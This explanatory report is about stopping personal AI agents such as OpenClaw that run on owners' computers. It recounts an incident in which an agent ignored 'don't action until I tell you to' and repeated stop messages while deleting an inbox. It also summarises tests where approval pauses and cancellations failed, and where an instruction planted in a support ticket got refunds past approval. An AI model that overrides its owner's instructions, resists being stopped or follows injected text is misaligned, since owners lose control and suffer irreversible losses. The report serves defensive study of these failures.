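# How to stop an AI agent that runs on your own computer, and who should provide the off switch

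## What runs where, and what it means for an agent to be stopped

A personal AI agent is a program that lets an AI model act for its owner in a loop, for example by sending email, editing files or running commands, without a person doing each step. Whereas a chatbot waits after each answer, an agent carries on until it has finished the task, and it may start the next one by itself, at a set hour or when a message comes in. UN University's *The Lobster in the Machine* describes this kind of AI as something that "runs without being summoned".

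The best-known example is OpenClaw, a free, open-source program that the developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. It runs on the owner's computer, and the owner sends it instructions through ordinary chat apps. According to *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, people installed it millions of times within days after it became popular in late January 2026, and Mac minis sold out because hobbyists wanted a separate machine to run their agents around the clock.

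It is unclear how many people use OpenClaw. In July 2026 the OpenClaw Foundation, the non-profit that now looks after the program, wrote that 4.5 million "new claws" were being born every week, but it didn't define a claw. Three months at that pace would make nearly 60 million, so the figure more likely counts downloads than people. The figures for Muse, Meta's rival product, are firmer. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, billing it as a personal agent for everyone (*Introducing Muse*, 2026). By October 1 it had 5 million downloads and 3 million weekly users (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s Muse app surpasses 5M downloads and 3M weekly users*). The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on Meta's internal data, reports that those 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week, while more than 4 million used it in some way. Perhaps a million people a week,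 then, used the agent without asking it for anything. Later in October Meta said that Muse had over 10 million users and that about a quarter of those who had set one up used it daily (Сизов, 2026, *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*, a Ukrainian report on the company's earnings call).

Closing an ordinary program usually ends it. An agent is harder to switch off because its parts are on several machines owned by different people and companies.

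### The parts of a personal agent

The model is the neural network that reads and produces text, including the decision about what to do next. The agent program is the software around the model that keeps the loop going, runs the tools and holds the settings. When an agent deletes an email, the agent program carries out the deletion, because the model can only produce text. OpenClaw is an agent program, and its owner can connect it to models from Anthropic, OpenAI or others, or to a model that runs on the same computer.

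Inside the agent program sits the gateway, an always-on process that receives messages and starts the agent's work. OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* specifies a single long-lived gateway per machine, which holds the connections to all the chat apps. A request typed into the messaging app Telegram goes through these steps:

1. Telegram's servers pass the message to the gateway, which starts a run: one stretch of agent work, from a request or trigger to its end.
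2. The agent program sends the model the request, together with its standing instructions and the recent conversation.
3. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for instance to search the mailbox for old newsletters.
4. The agent program carries that out and sends the result back to the model.
5. The exchange of tool requests and results repeats until the model produces a final answer, which the gateway posts in the Telegram chat.

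Tools are the actions the agent program can take at step 4, such as running a command, driving a web browser, reading a file, or sending a message. By default, they have broad access. OpenClaw gives each agent a working folder, but its FAQ describes the folder as a starting point and "not a hard sandbox". The agent can open files elsewhere on the computer unless the owner turns sandboxing on. Many owners skip such precautions. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security (2026) that "a lot of people are just spinning this up on their laptop".

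Some tools also start work that continues without the model. A command can run in the background as its own process, and OpenClaw has a separate instruction for killing such processes. If the model writes a script that deletes mail and the agent program launches it, the script can keep deleting mail without further decisions from the model. The agent can also hand part of a task to a helper agent (OpenClaw's term is sub-agent), which works in its own session and reports back with a summary.

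To act on an account, the agent needs a credential, which can be a password, an API key (a long secret string by which a program identifies itself to a service), a token or a logged-in browser session. OpenClaw keeps its keys and tokens in files on the computer where the gateway runs. It can also attach to the owner's browser and then act on any site where that browser is logged in. Google decides whether a Gmail token works, and can reject it without changing the copy on the owner's disk.

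The last two parts are the chat channel and the process supervisor. The chat channel is the conversation in which the owner gives the agent commands. The process supervisor is the part of the operating system that starts background programs and restarts them when they exit. It is launchd on a Mac, systemd on Linux, and Task Scheduler on Windows. OpenClaw relies on it to restart the gateway after a crash, but it can also restart the gateway after the owner has killed it on purpose.

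### Local, hybrid and cloud-hosted agents

An agent is local when the agent program and the model both run on the user's machine, cloud-hosted when both run on a company's servers, and hybrid when they are split between the two.

| Part | Local | Hybrid (typical home set-up) | Cloud-hosted | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Owner's computer | Model provider's data centre | Company's data centre | Local: anyone logged in to the computer. Otherwise the provider, and the owner through account settings |
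| Agent program and gateway | Owner's computer | Owner's computer | Company's servers | At home: anyone logged in to the computer, on the spot or remotely. In the cloud: the company, and the owner only through its app |
| Process supervisor | Owner's operating system | Owner's operating system | Company's own equivalent | At home: anyone logged in with sufficient rights. In the cloud: the company |
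| Tools | Owner's computer, acting on files and online accounts | Owner's computer, acting on files and online accounts | Company's servers, acting mainly on online accounts | Whoever controls the agent program |
| Credentials | Files and browser sessions on the owner's computer | The same, plus a key or login for the model | Company's servers | The owner from any device, through each service's security settings; the service itself |
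| Chat channel | Chat company's servers, or a window on the same computer | Chat company's servers | Usually the company's own app | The owner from a phone; the company that runs the channel |

The middle column covers many machines that their owners would call local. For example, a Mac mini that runs OpenClaw with a model from Anthropic or OpenAI is a hybrid agent. Its memory, settings and credentials stay on the machine, but every decision about what to do next comes from a data centre. OpenClaw's FAQ lists the traffic to model providers and chat platforms as "remote by necessity", although the OpenClaw Foundation describes its aim as "Your agent, your machine, your rules" and contrasts this with AI locked in someone else's cloud.

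A fully local agent needs a model on the machine itself. One way to set this up is NemoClaw, an Nvidia package that installs OpenClaw together with Nvidia's open models. Even then, any orders the owner sends over Telegram pass through Telegram's servers.

Some owners reverse this split by putting the gateway on a rented server, which stays on all the time, and connecting the home computer to it as what OpenClaw calls a node. The server then runs the loop and can use the home computer's screen, camera and command line. Unplugging the home computer takes those tools away, but the agent keeps running on the server.

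Muse appears to be cloud-hosted. Its security features include a "Muse Secure VM" (a virtual machine, or simulated computer), and Mark Zuckerberg has promised a later version that would prevent even Meta from viewing users' content, as Сизов reported. That promise would make little sense if the agent ran on people's own hardware. A Muse user has no gateway at home to shut down and depends on whatever controls Meta offers.

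The OpenClaw FAQ cited here dates from May 2026. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists later changes to installation, the browser interface, automations and security, so a newer copy of OpenClaw may differ in its details.

### An example: the Mac mini at home

Suppose someone runs OpenClaw on a Mac mini at home, under launchd and with a cloud model. The agent has access to the owner's Gmail account and takes commands from the owner through a Telegram chat. One scheduled job tidies the inbox every morning at seven, and one helper agent is sorting an old archive folder. The owner has asked the agent to clear out newsletters and gone into town. The agent has misjudged what counts as a newsletter and is now deleting 100 emails a minute. The owner has a phone and is 20 minutes from home.

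This scenario is hypothetical, and its numbers are round to keep the arithmetic easy. A similar situation occurred in February 2026, when Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, had to run to a Mac mini because messages from a phone did not stop OpenClaw from deleting an inbox.

From a phone, the owner can open the Telegram chat and, in a browser, the account pages of Google and the model provider, but cannot by default connect to the gateway. OpenClaw's gateway listens at 127.0.0.1, which accepts connections only from programs on the same computer. To connect from elsewhere, the owner has to set up a private network or an encrypted tunnel beforehand. OpenClaw has had phone apps since June 2026, as Hale (2026) reported in *OpenClaw reveals iOS and Android mobile apps at last*. But the Android app is a companion app that requires a gateway running on a computer, according to the store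 description reproduced by Similarweb.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

When the owner finally says that the agent has stopped, this can mean four different things.

*The current run has ended.* The main agent stops deleting. But the gateway is still running, and at seven the next morning the scheduled job will start a new run with the same mailbox and perhaps the same misunderstanding. The model may get another turn sooner than that. By default, OpenClaw also starts a periodic check, the heartbeat, every 30 minutes (every hour with some kinds of login), which gives the model a turn unless the heartbeat's checklist file is empty.

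*The process is gone and will not restart.* A gateway that launchd restarts ten seconds later has not stopped in any useful sense. While the gateway is down, OpenClaw's scheduled jobs don't run, because the scheduler runs inside the gateway. The jobs remain on disk, though, and resume when the gateway next starts, no matter who starts it. The Gmail credential also still works for any program that has a copy.

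*The agent holds no working credentials.* The owner can revoke the agent's access from the phone, at least for Gmail, without touching the Mac mini. The gateway may keep running and the model may keep sending deletion requests, but Google rejects them. Some tokens keep working for a while after the owner revokes access, so Google may not reject the requests immediately. Losing Gmail access also doesn't affect what the agent can do to files on the Mac mini or to other accounts it can log in to.

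*No leftover work can still take effect.* Leftover work is anything that can cause a side effect (a change outside the agent, such as a deleted email or a payment) after the agent appears to have stopped. In this example, it could be the seven o'clock job, the helper agent in the archive folder, any script the agent launched in the background, or any message waiting in a queue. This is the strictest meaning of "stopped" and the hardest to confirm, because the owner has to know where to look for work that isn't visible.

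One kind of stop doesn't guarantee another. An owner can cut off Gmail while the process keeps running, or kill the process and leave every credential valid. Which kind the owner needs depends on the situation. If the agent is emptying the owner's inbox, ending the run and revoking the Gmail credential work equally well, so the faster one is better. Before going to bed that night, the owner has reason to want all four kinds.

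### How long a stop takes, and what the delay costs

Two lines of arithmetic make it possible to compare ways of stopping:

time to stop = time to notice + time to reach the switch + time for the switch to take effect

harm = rate of action × time to stop

The time to stop is measured from the first unwanted deletion. Suppose the agent deletes 100 emails a minute, the owner notices after 5 minutes and takes half a minute to type a message in Telegram, and the message works immediately. The agent stops after 5.5 minutes, having deleted 550 emails. If the message does not work and the owner has to travel home, the 20-minute journey and another half-minute at the keyboard bring the total to at least 26 minutes and 2,600 emails. If the owner is at lunch and notices only after an hour, the agent has already deleted 6,000 emails before anyone tries to stop it.

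The switch's speed matters least in these calculations. Stopping the agent in one second instead of ten would save 15 emails, while a working switch on the phone saves 2,050. This ordering holds for an agent that works at this pace and an owner who is away from home, but it would not hold for a switch with a long built-in delay, such as one that relies on a token that stays valid for many minutes after the owner withdraws it.

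The formula is crude because it treats every action as equally harmful and assumes a single stream of actions. One mistaken bank transfer can do more harm than the loss of a thousand newsletters, and deleting an email does little harm if the owner can restore it from the trash. If the stop message ends the main run but misses the helper agent, an owner who sees the main deletions stop and puts the phone away leaves the helper running. The helper continues at its own rate until it is stopped too, and the total harm is the sum of the harm from both.

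## Telling the agent to stop

An owner who sees an agent doing the wrong thing will usually tell it to stop in the chat where the job began. This is an in-band stop, because the message goes through the same channel and program as the agent's ordinary instructions. It takes seconds, needs no preparation and can be sent from anywhere with a phone signal. Whether the agent stops depends on how its program handles the message.

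### Summer Yue's inbox

Yue had been using OpenClaw on a small test inbox for weeks before trying it on a real one in February 2026. Yue asked it to check the inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, ending the request with "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) describes Yue's post and screenshot. In the screenshot, one command is meant to trash everything older than February 15 that isn't on a keep list, and a comment beside another command reads "Keep looping until we clear everything old".

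At 6:00 pm Yue asked from a phone what was going on, then wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, so Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut it down there. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes Yue later telling the agent that it did not stop "until I killed all the processes on the host".

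Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports hundreds, and IBTimes UK reports thousands. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, told the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails. The times and wording of the stop messages are more certain, since they come from the screenshot.

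Yue blamed compaction for the lost instruction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation grows too long, the agent program compacts it by replacing the older part with a summary. Yue's real inbox was much bigger than the test inbox, and Yue concluded that the summary had left out the order to wait. This explanation is plausible, but it is Yue's own, and Yue was unsure about part of it. Before the incident, Yue had deleted every "be proactive" instruction found in the agent's settings files. Yue wrote that perhaps one remained, adding "that's the part I haven't figured out yet".

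People who had seen only the posts offered other explanations. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, suggests that the agent reverted to what it had done in the test inbox. Readers quoted in Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* thought that an instruction given only in the chat would almost certainly disappear eventually, but that one in the agent's memory file would have survived. The agent later added the rule to that file. But the agent program does not enforce rules in a memory file; the model only receives them as text.

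Compaction can explain why the deletions began. It doesn't explain why three new messages failed to end them.

### Where a stop message goes

An agent program can handle a stop message in two ways. It can pass the message to the model as text at the model's next turn, and whether the agent stops then depends on how the model responds. Or it can check each incoming message against a list of stop commands and, if it finds a match, cancel the run before the message reaches the model. The second method doesn't rely on the model's judgement, but it works only if the owner types a command on the list.

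OpenClaw already had a list of stop words in February. Some readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was built into the program, and the project's code confirms this. According to OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, the change that lengthened the list, the old version contained six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt. The command /stop also worked. The program ignored capitalization and surrounding spaces but otherwise required an exact match, so "stop!" would have failed. None of Yue's three orders was on the list.

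They therefore went to the model as ordinary text, and may have arrived late. An anonymous guide, OpenClaw Optimization's *streaming and queue mode*, gives OpenClaw's default setting around that time as "collect", which holds incoming messages until the agent finishes its current turn. With that setting, the model would have received "Do not do that" only after the deletions were over. The guide is weak evidence, and Yue may have changed the setting, but a delay would fit the screenshot.

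The developers reacted fast. Release notes from OpenClaw (2026) for version 2026.2.24 list many new stop phrases, including some in other languages, and say the program now accepts punctuation at the end of a stop phrase. The update feed from OpenClaw (2026) dates that version to the early hours of February 25, two days after Yue's post. The entry doesn't mention Yue, but all three of Yue's orders are among the new phrases. "Do not do that" was added late; one test in the code change described above still checked that the program would *not* treat it as a stop.

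A bare "stop" would probably have ended Yue's run, but it might not have been enough if the agent had already launched its deletion loop as a separate process. Two minutes also passed between the first unsuccessful order and the last. At the pace of the Mac mini example, an agent would delete 200 emails in that time.

### What OpenClaw's stop covers now

OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* currently lists about 20 English phrases, from "stop" and "halt" to "please stop". It no longer includes "wait". The phrase must still be the whole message. This strictness is useful because an owner might write "stop archiving the ones from my bank" to correct the agent without wanting to end the job. But an owner in a panic may well type "stop deleting my emails", which isn't on the list.

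What happens to that message depends on the queue mode, the setting for messages that arrive during a run. By May 2026 the default was "steer", according to OpenClaw's *Messages and delivery*. With this setting, the program tries to put the message into the run already in progress. OpenClaw's *Steering queue* gives the details:

1. If a tool is running, it finishes first.
2. If the model has asked for several tool calls one after another, the program skips those that haven't started, provided that at least one has. If the model has asked for them in parallel, they all go ahead.
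3. The program adds the owner's message after the tool results and calls the model, which decides what to do next.

Step 1 can take a long time. Suppose the agent on the Mac mini is running a single command that deletes 3,000 emails at 100 a minute. The owner's message arrives after five and a half minutes, when 550 emails are gone. The model doesn't get the message until the command finishes 24 and a half minutes later, when all 3,000 have been deleted. OpenClaw's browser interface has a "Send now" link that can interrupt some running tools, but an owner who has only Telegram can't click it.

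In "interrupt" mode, any new message cancels the current run and starts a new one with that message. "Stop deleting my emails" would work, but an afterthought such as "also, skip the ones from my sister" would cancel the job too. The same documentation recommends this mode or /stop for ending work that is already running, and notes that a stop request in ordinary language "does not confirm that the active turn stopped". A recognised stop command goes through a separate cancellation path, which reports what it did.

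When February's code change was made, /stop already did more than end the main run. It also cleared the messages waiting in that conversation and stopped any helper agents started from it, with a count in the reply. OpenClaw's *Command queue* explains that a stop for the whole conversation cancels the waiting messages before the active runs, because otherwise the end of one run could start the next. In the Mac mini example, /stop should therefore also end the archive helper if the owner started it from the same chat, but the seven o'clock job would still run the next morning.

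Background processes are a bigger gap. To stop a command that the agent has started in the background, the owner must give the agent the process's identifier and ask it to kill the process. This request goes to the model as text, so the owner is relying on the same model that has just misread an instruction.

A recognised command can also fail if the developers haven't connected it to what the program is doing at that moment. The Openclaw Newsletter (2026) lists a fix for /compact, the command an owner uses to compress a conversation by hand. During a long compaction, /stop had no effect because the program hadn't registered the compaction as something that could be cancelled.

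OpenClaw's documentation has sometimes described its typed stop as "out-of-band" because it bypasses the model. The command still needs the chat service to deliver it and the gateway to act on it, so it does nothing if the gateway hangs. This report therefore treats it as an in-band stop.

### Khan's tests of stop controls

OpenClaw's documentation describes what should happen after a stop. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested this in six agent frameworks, the software libraries developers use to build agents: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. OpenClaw wasn't among them, so the results don't measure how well its stop works, but they do show how easily a stop control can do less than it is supposed to.

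Developers using these frameworks can make an agent pause for a person's approval, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan took such controls to imply four promises:

- During a pause for approval, no action that the pause is meant to hold back takes effect.
- An action that the person rejects never happens.
- After a pause, the agent doesn't repeat actions it has already completed.
- Once the program has reported a cancellation or timeout, no further action takes effect.

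Khan's tests left out the AI model, which removed its randomness. Khan wrote very small workflows out of ordinary functions, in which each "action" only added a line to a log, and decided in advance what would count as a failure. The log showed whether an action had happened before or after the pause, rejection, cancellation or timeout. Each result was the same in at least three separate computing environments.

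| Failure | LangGraph | LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex | Microsoft | OpenAI | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A parallel action proceeds during an approval pause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Has no approval step before actions |
| An action repeats when the run resumes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Not tested |
| An action lands after cancellation | Yes, if the tool runs on a separate thread | Yes | Yes, if on a separate thread | Yes, if on a separate thread | Yes, if on a separate thread | Yes, if on a separate thread |
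| An action lands after a timeout | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No; refuses some unsafe set-ups | The action lands, and only then does the program report the timeout |

Khan considers the first failure the most serious. When an agent does two things at once and one of them leads to a request for approval, the framework pauses that branch but lets the other continue. If the other branch sends an email, the email has gone before the person can answer. Reacting faster doesn't help. In one demonstration, a script sent the rejection faster than any person could, but a web request from the parallel branch had already arrived 512 milliseconds earlier.

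Khan also ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows in LangGraph to find out which actions still run while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 actions scheduled for the same step as the approval request ran during the pause. None of the 363 actions that came after the request on the same branch ran, nor did any of the 331 parallel actions scheduled for later steps. An approval request therefore holds back the actions a developer places after it, but not those scheduled for the same step.

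LangGraph can repeat actions because it resumes by running the interrupted step again from the beginning. If the step sends an email and then asks for approval, the email goes out twice. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

The failure after cancellation matters most to an owner who has just typed "stop". The program reports that it has cancelled the run, but a tool on a separate thread (a strand of work that runs alongside the main program) still finishes. In three of the Python frameworks, tools written to run without a separate thread stopped cleanly, but the owner can't tell which kind is running. Khan ranks this failure lower because it affects only the one action in progress. That limits the harm if the action is sending a single email, but much less if it is running a script that empties a mailbox.

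### How often the approval failure occurs

An action can get past an approval pause only if the model requests it in the same turn as something else. Khan gave several models ten tasks written to make this possible, with 100 runs of each task. GPT-4o grouped its requests in a way that could let an action skip approval in 14% of runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 8%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 2%. DeepSeek's V4-flash never did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may behave differently.

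Khan then connected live models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble:

| Model | Runs | Actions that took effect during the pause |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 300 | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 300 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 300 | 26 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 300 | 0 |
| Total | 1,200 | 215 |

The total comes to 18%, which measures how often these models group requests on these tasks, not how often actions escape in everyday use. Khan chose the tasks and put the consequential action on a branch beside the approval pause, and the action escaped in all 215 cases where a model grouped its requests. When Khan repeated the GPT-4o runs with two other frameworks, 121 of 300 actions escaped in LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 in LangGraph.js.

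How often the models trigger the fault depends a good deal on the job. They seldom did so on more natural tasks. Khan looked at 431 turns from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work for shops and airlines designed by other researchers. Two models made 71 sets of requests that included an action needing approval, and none of those sets also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to gather information first and then act one step at a time. However, GPT-4o requested two consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 sets. When Khan gave it jobs that naturally involve two separate actions, such as publishing software and announcing it, it requested both at once in all 500 runs.

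It can also depend on what the agent reads. Khan planted an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket, a trick known as prompt injection. GPT-4o produced the dangerous grouping in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none. The refund went through during the approval pause in all 121 of those runs. An agent that reads its owner's email is open to the same trick, since anyone can email the owner.

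Khan also searched the frameworks' public bug reports and found 13 that directly described failures of this kind. Six were about repeated actions, two about cancellation and five about parallel approval requests. One LlamaIndex user reported a process that ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. No one reported an action going ahead while they were deciding whether to approve it, so the evidence for that failure comes from Khan's experiments. People may not notice it, because an email sent just before a rejection looks much like one sent by mistake. The 13 reports confirm that some of these faults affect real users, but don't show how many.

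### A gate outside the agent

Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the agent framework. Before a tool does anything that affects the outside world, it must ask the gate for permission. The gate checks each request in a fixed order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already allowed the same action in the same run, it refuses the repeat.
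3. If a person has rejected the action, it refuses.
4. If the action needs approval, it holds the request until a person decides.
5. Otherwise it lets the action go ahead.

The framework may still continue work it should have paused or cancelled, but the gate blocks it. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate, no action escaped. SoundGate also stopped all the planted refunds. On the τ-bench tasks, it added about a millisecond to each action and refused no legitimate ones. Khan proved the main properties for a formal model of the gate, then compared that model with the actual code over 12 million operations and found no differences.

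All this works only if every tool that can affect the outside world goes through the gate, a condition Khan calls complete mediation. The easiest way to arrange this is to wrap each tool in code that asks for permission before the tool runs. If the developer forgets to wrap one, it runs without asking and nobody gets a warning. A stricter method is to have the operating system block all of the agent's network connections except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error the first time it tries to connect, so someone is likely to notice. Files need separate restrictions, because deleting a document on the same computer doesn't require a network connection.

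Even with every tool wrapped, the gate can check only the requests it receives. If it allows a single command that deletes 3,000 emails, a later cancellation won't stop that command. To allow the deletions to be stopped halfway, the developer would have to make the tool request approval for each email or small batch.

SoundGate is available as a Python package, but someone has to build it into the agent's tools. Khan tested it with frameworks rather than with a finished personal agent such as OpenClaw. The operating-system restrictions in Khan's tests are Linux features, so they aren't available to an agent running directly on a Mac mini. If typing "stop" doesn't work there, the owner's next step is to end the agent's processes on the machine itself, as Yue did.

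## Ending the process and keeping it from restarting

Yue's inbox was safe only once the processes on the Mac mini had stopped. Killing a process is an out-of-band stop, which means the operating system ends the agent program without relying on the program or the model to respond. But the owner needs a way to reach the machine, and an always-on agent usually runs under a process supervisor, which may restart it seconds later.

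### The polite signal and the forced one

On a Mac or Linux computer, the usual way to end a program from outside is to send it a signal. SIGTERM is a request to exit. A program can catch it, save its files and close its connections before exiting, but it can also ignore it. With SIGKILL, the operating system ends the program at once, without running any more of the program's code. Activity Monitor on a Mac offers roughly the same choice with Quit and Force Quit.

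OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* describes what the gateway does after a polite signal:

1. It stops accepting new requests and scheduled wake-ups.
2. It records which conversations have work in progress, which may take up to ten seconds.
3. It cancels that work. A cancelled run normally has two seconds to send off its partial reply.
4. It ends ordinary background commands, closes its databases and exits.

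An agent working at 100 emails a minute gets through about 17 in ten seconds. A forced signal prevents that, but it skips all four steps, and the how-to site All Things How warns that this can leave chat connections and session files in an inconsistent state. The forced signal makes sense when the polite one has had no effect after perhaps 15 seconds. OpenClaw's chat command for ending background commands once sent SIGKILL without trying the polite signal first, which GitLab's *CVE-2026-35667* (2026) lists as a security flaw.

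### Programs that outlive the gateway

Each command the agent runs becomes a child process of the gateway, and ending the gateway doesn't necessarily end the command. According to OpenClaw's *Background exec and process tool*, a graceful shutdown ends ordinary commands on every system, and on Linux they also end if the gateway crashes or someone kills it. On a Mac, a command can survive a forced kill until it next writes output. A script that deletes emails without printing anything could therefore go on to empty the mailbox, but it would end almost immediately if it printed a line for every email.

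Some commands keep running even after a graceful stop. The model can start a command as "durable", which places it directly under launchd or systemd so that it keeps running while the gateway is down. On a Mac, OpenClaw neither lists nor stops a program that detaches itself from the group of processes it started in.

OpenClaw can also run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as a child process. If the gateway stops without cleaning up, Codex may be left running. OpenClaw's *Codex process recovery* explains that the gateway looks for these orphaned processes when it next starts, and again before it launches another Codex process. This clean-up is little help to an owner who doesn't intend to restart the gateway, and OpenClaw doesn't yet have it on Windows.

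A container is an environment in which programs run isolated from the rest of the computer. If the whole agent program runs inside one, stopping the container ends everything in it. Docker, the most common container software, sends the polite signal to the container's main process and, by default, the forced one ten seconds later. But many owners run only the agent's commands in a container and keep the gateway outside it. The gateway can't monitor what happens inside that container, so after a restart OpenClaw warns only that the command may still be running. The owner has to stop the container separately.

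An owner who doesn't want to hunt for stray processes can switch off the gateway's automatic start and then restart the computer. The restart ends both detached and durable commands, but it doesn't remove anything the agent has registered with the operating system to start automatically.

### Why a killed gateway comes back

A supervisor can't tell a crash from an owner's decision to kill the process. On a Mac, the KeepAlive setting makes launchd restart a program whenever it exits. *How to Properly Close Clawdbot Daemon*, a user's guide that uses OpenClaw's earlier name, reports that launchd restarts the agent immediately after a user kills it from Activity Monitor or the command line. A developer who asked *Can we disable KeepAlive temporarily for launchctl* on Apple's forum had the same problem with a different program. The developer's script sent SIGTERM, waited for the program to exit,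 and then unloaded it from launchd, but launchd had already started a new copy.

An owner can also mistake a delayed restart for a permanent stop. After a burst of crashes, launchd may stop restarting the gateway for an hour or so. OpenClaw's *Gateway service and process* notes that an interactive login or a connection to the gateway's dashboard can start it again, so an owner who logs in to check that a crashed agent has stopped may restart it. The same page suggests a watchdog for always-on Macs, a script that checks every five minutes whether the gateway is running and restarts it if not. An owner who has installed one has a second supervisor to account for besides launchd.

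A frozen gateway also restarts automatically. If its main thread makes no progress for five minutes, a monitor inside OpenClaw kills the process with SIGKILL, and the supervisor starts a new one.

### Stopping the service on macOS, Linux and Windows

The remedy is to send the stop command to the supervisor instead of the process. OpenClaw has one command for this, `openclaw gateway stop`, but its effect depends on the operating system. The table follows OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, except for the built-in Linux and Windows controls in the last row.

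| | macOS | Linux | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | launchd | systemd | Task Scheduler |
| Effect of the stop command | Unloads the service and waits for its processes to exit | Has systemd stop the service | Asks the gateway to finish and exit; if it doesn't respond, ends it and its child processes |
| Immediate restart | No | No | No, after a clean exit |
| Start at the next login or boot | Yes | Yes, if the service normally starts then | Yes, if the task normally starts then |
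| How to keep it off | Add `--disable` to the command | Use systemd's own disable command | Disable the task in Task Scheduler |

On a Mac, the ordinary stop lasts only for the current session. With `--disable`, the gateway stays off across reboots until someone runs `openclaw gateway start`. The Mac app may restart the gateway, however. According to OpenClaw's notes on the app, in local mode it makes sure the service is loaded and starts the gateway if necessary. It is safer to quit the app as well, and not to reopen it to check whether the agent has stopped.

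The `--disable` option doesn't exist on Linux. Stopping the gateway there prevents it from restarting automatically when it exits, but it still starts at the next login or boot. An owner who stops the agent in the evening may find it working again in the morning if a system update reboots the computer overnight. The owner can also mask the service in systemd, which blocks even a deliberate start. OpenClaw never removes a mask by itself.

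On Windows, the stop command checks whether the gateway has released its network port and reports the result as inconclusive if the check takes longer than five seconds. The owner can then run `openclaw gateway status --deep`, which is worth doing after any stop.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response*, a checklist for owners who suspect a break-in, lists stopping the gateway first and replacing its keys and passwords later. That order is sensible because changing a dozen passwords takes a while. But the first step is to quit the Mac app or "terminate" the gateway process, and the gateway will restart if the owner terminates it with an ordinary kill command. The checklist would be better if it gave the service command instead of "terminate".

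### Why a stop from the chat is only "scheduled"

An owner can also request a shutdown of the whole gateway from a chat that the gateway hosts. The stop phrases in the previous section only end a run. If the shutdown request is approved, the reply is "Scheduled Gateway stop".

The wording is cautious because the gateway sends the reply itself and can't confirm its own exit once it has shut down. So it prepares the stop, sends the reply, winds down its work, and then has the supervisor stop the service. On Linux, the command for that last step would normally stop along with the gateway, so OpenClaw runs it separately under systemd.

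Even after the reply, systemd can reject the stop at the last moment, in which case the gateway restarts inside the same process. OpenClaw also doesn't guarantee that the reply will reach the owner, and recommends checking the service from a separate command line after an unexpected disconnection. An owner with only a phone can check by messaging the agent. An answer proves that the gateway is running, but a lack of one could mean that it has frozen rather than stopped.

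### What the agent does when it starts again

A stopped job may resume when OpenClaw next starts. OpenClaw automatically sends each interrupted conversation one message telling the agent, in the words of OpenClaw's documentation, to "inspect current state and continue". The browser interface hides this message from the chat, so the owner sees only that the agent has gone back to work. A forced kill doesn't prevent the job from resuming, because OpenClaw identifies unfinished runs from its own records.

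Queued messages also survive a restart, and the model receives them after the automatic one. If the owner had typed "stop deleting my emails", which isn't a recognised stop phrase, and the message was still queued when the gateway went down, the model would receive the instruction to continue before the order to stop.

OpenClaw's documentation is inconsistent about whether a job resumes after an ordinary stop. The service page says that an ordinary stop does not schedule any recovery, but the recovery page covers stops as well as restarts. It is safer to assume that the job will resume.

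OpenClaw doesn't resume conversations that have finished or are idle, so if the chat still works, the owner can send a recognised stop command before shutting down the gateway. Another setting tells OpenClaw to discard work from before a deliberate stop, but the owner has to label each period of running and change the label before the next start. This setting suits companies that manage many gateways better than someone with a Mac mini.

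When the gateway starts again, OpenClaw can run some of the scheduled jobs it missed while the gateway was off. If the owner starts the gateway at nine, the seven o'clock inbox job may run then.

### How Hermes Agent differs

Hermes Agent, a program from the AI company Nous Research, resembles OpenClaw in most of these respects. Its gateway runs under launchd or systemd, and it has a `/stop` command in the chat and a `hermes gateway stop` command on the machine. Nous Research's *Running Many Gateways at Once* describes gateways that restart after a crash and at login.

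Nous Research's agent is more careful than OpenClaw about interrupted work. After a restart, it posts a note in the chat. When the user replies, the conversation resumes where it left off, according to Nous Research's *Messaging Gateway*. An owner who stopped the agent on purpose at least has a chance to reply with different instructions. OpenClaw would do well to copy this, since people who have just killed a program seldom want it to continue the same job.

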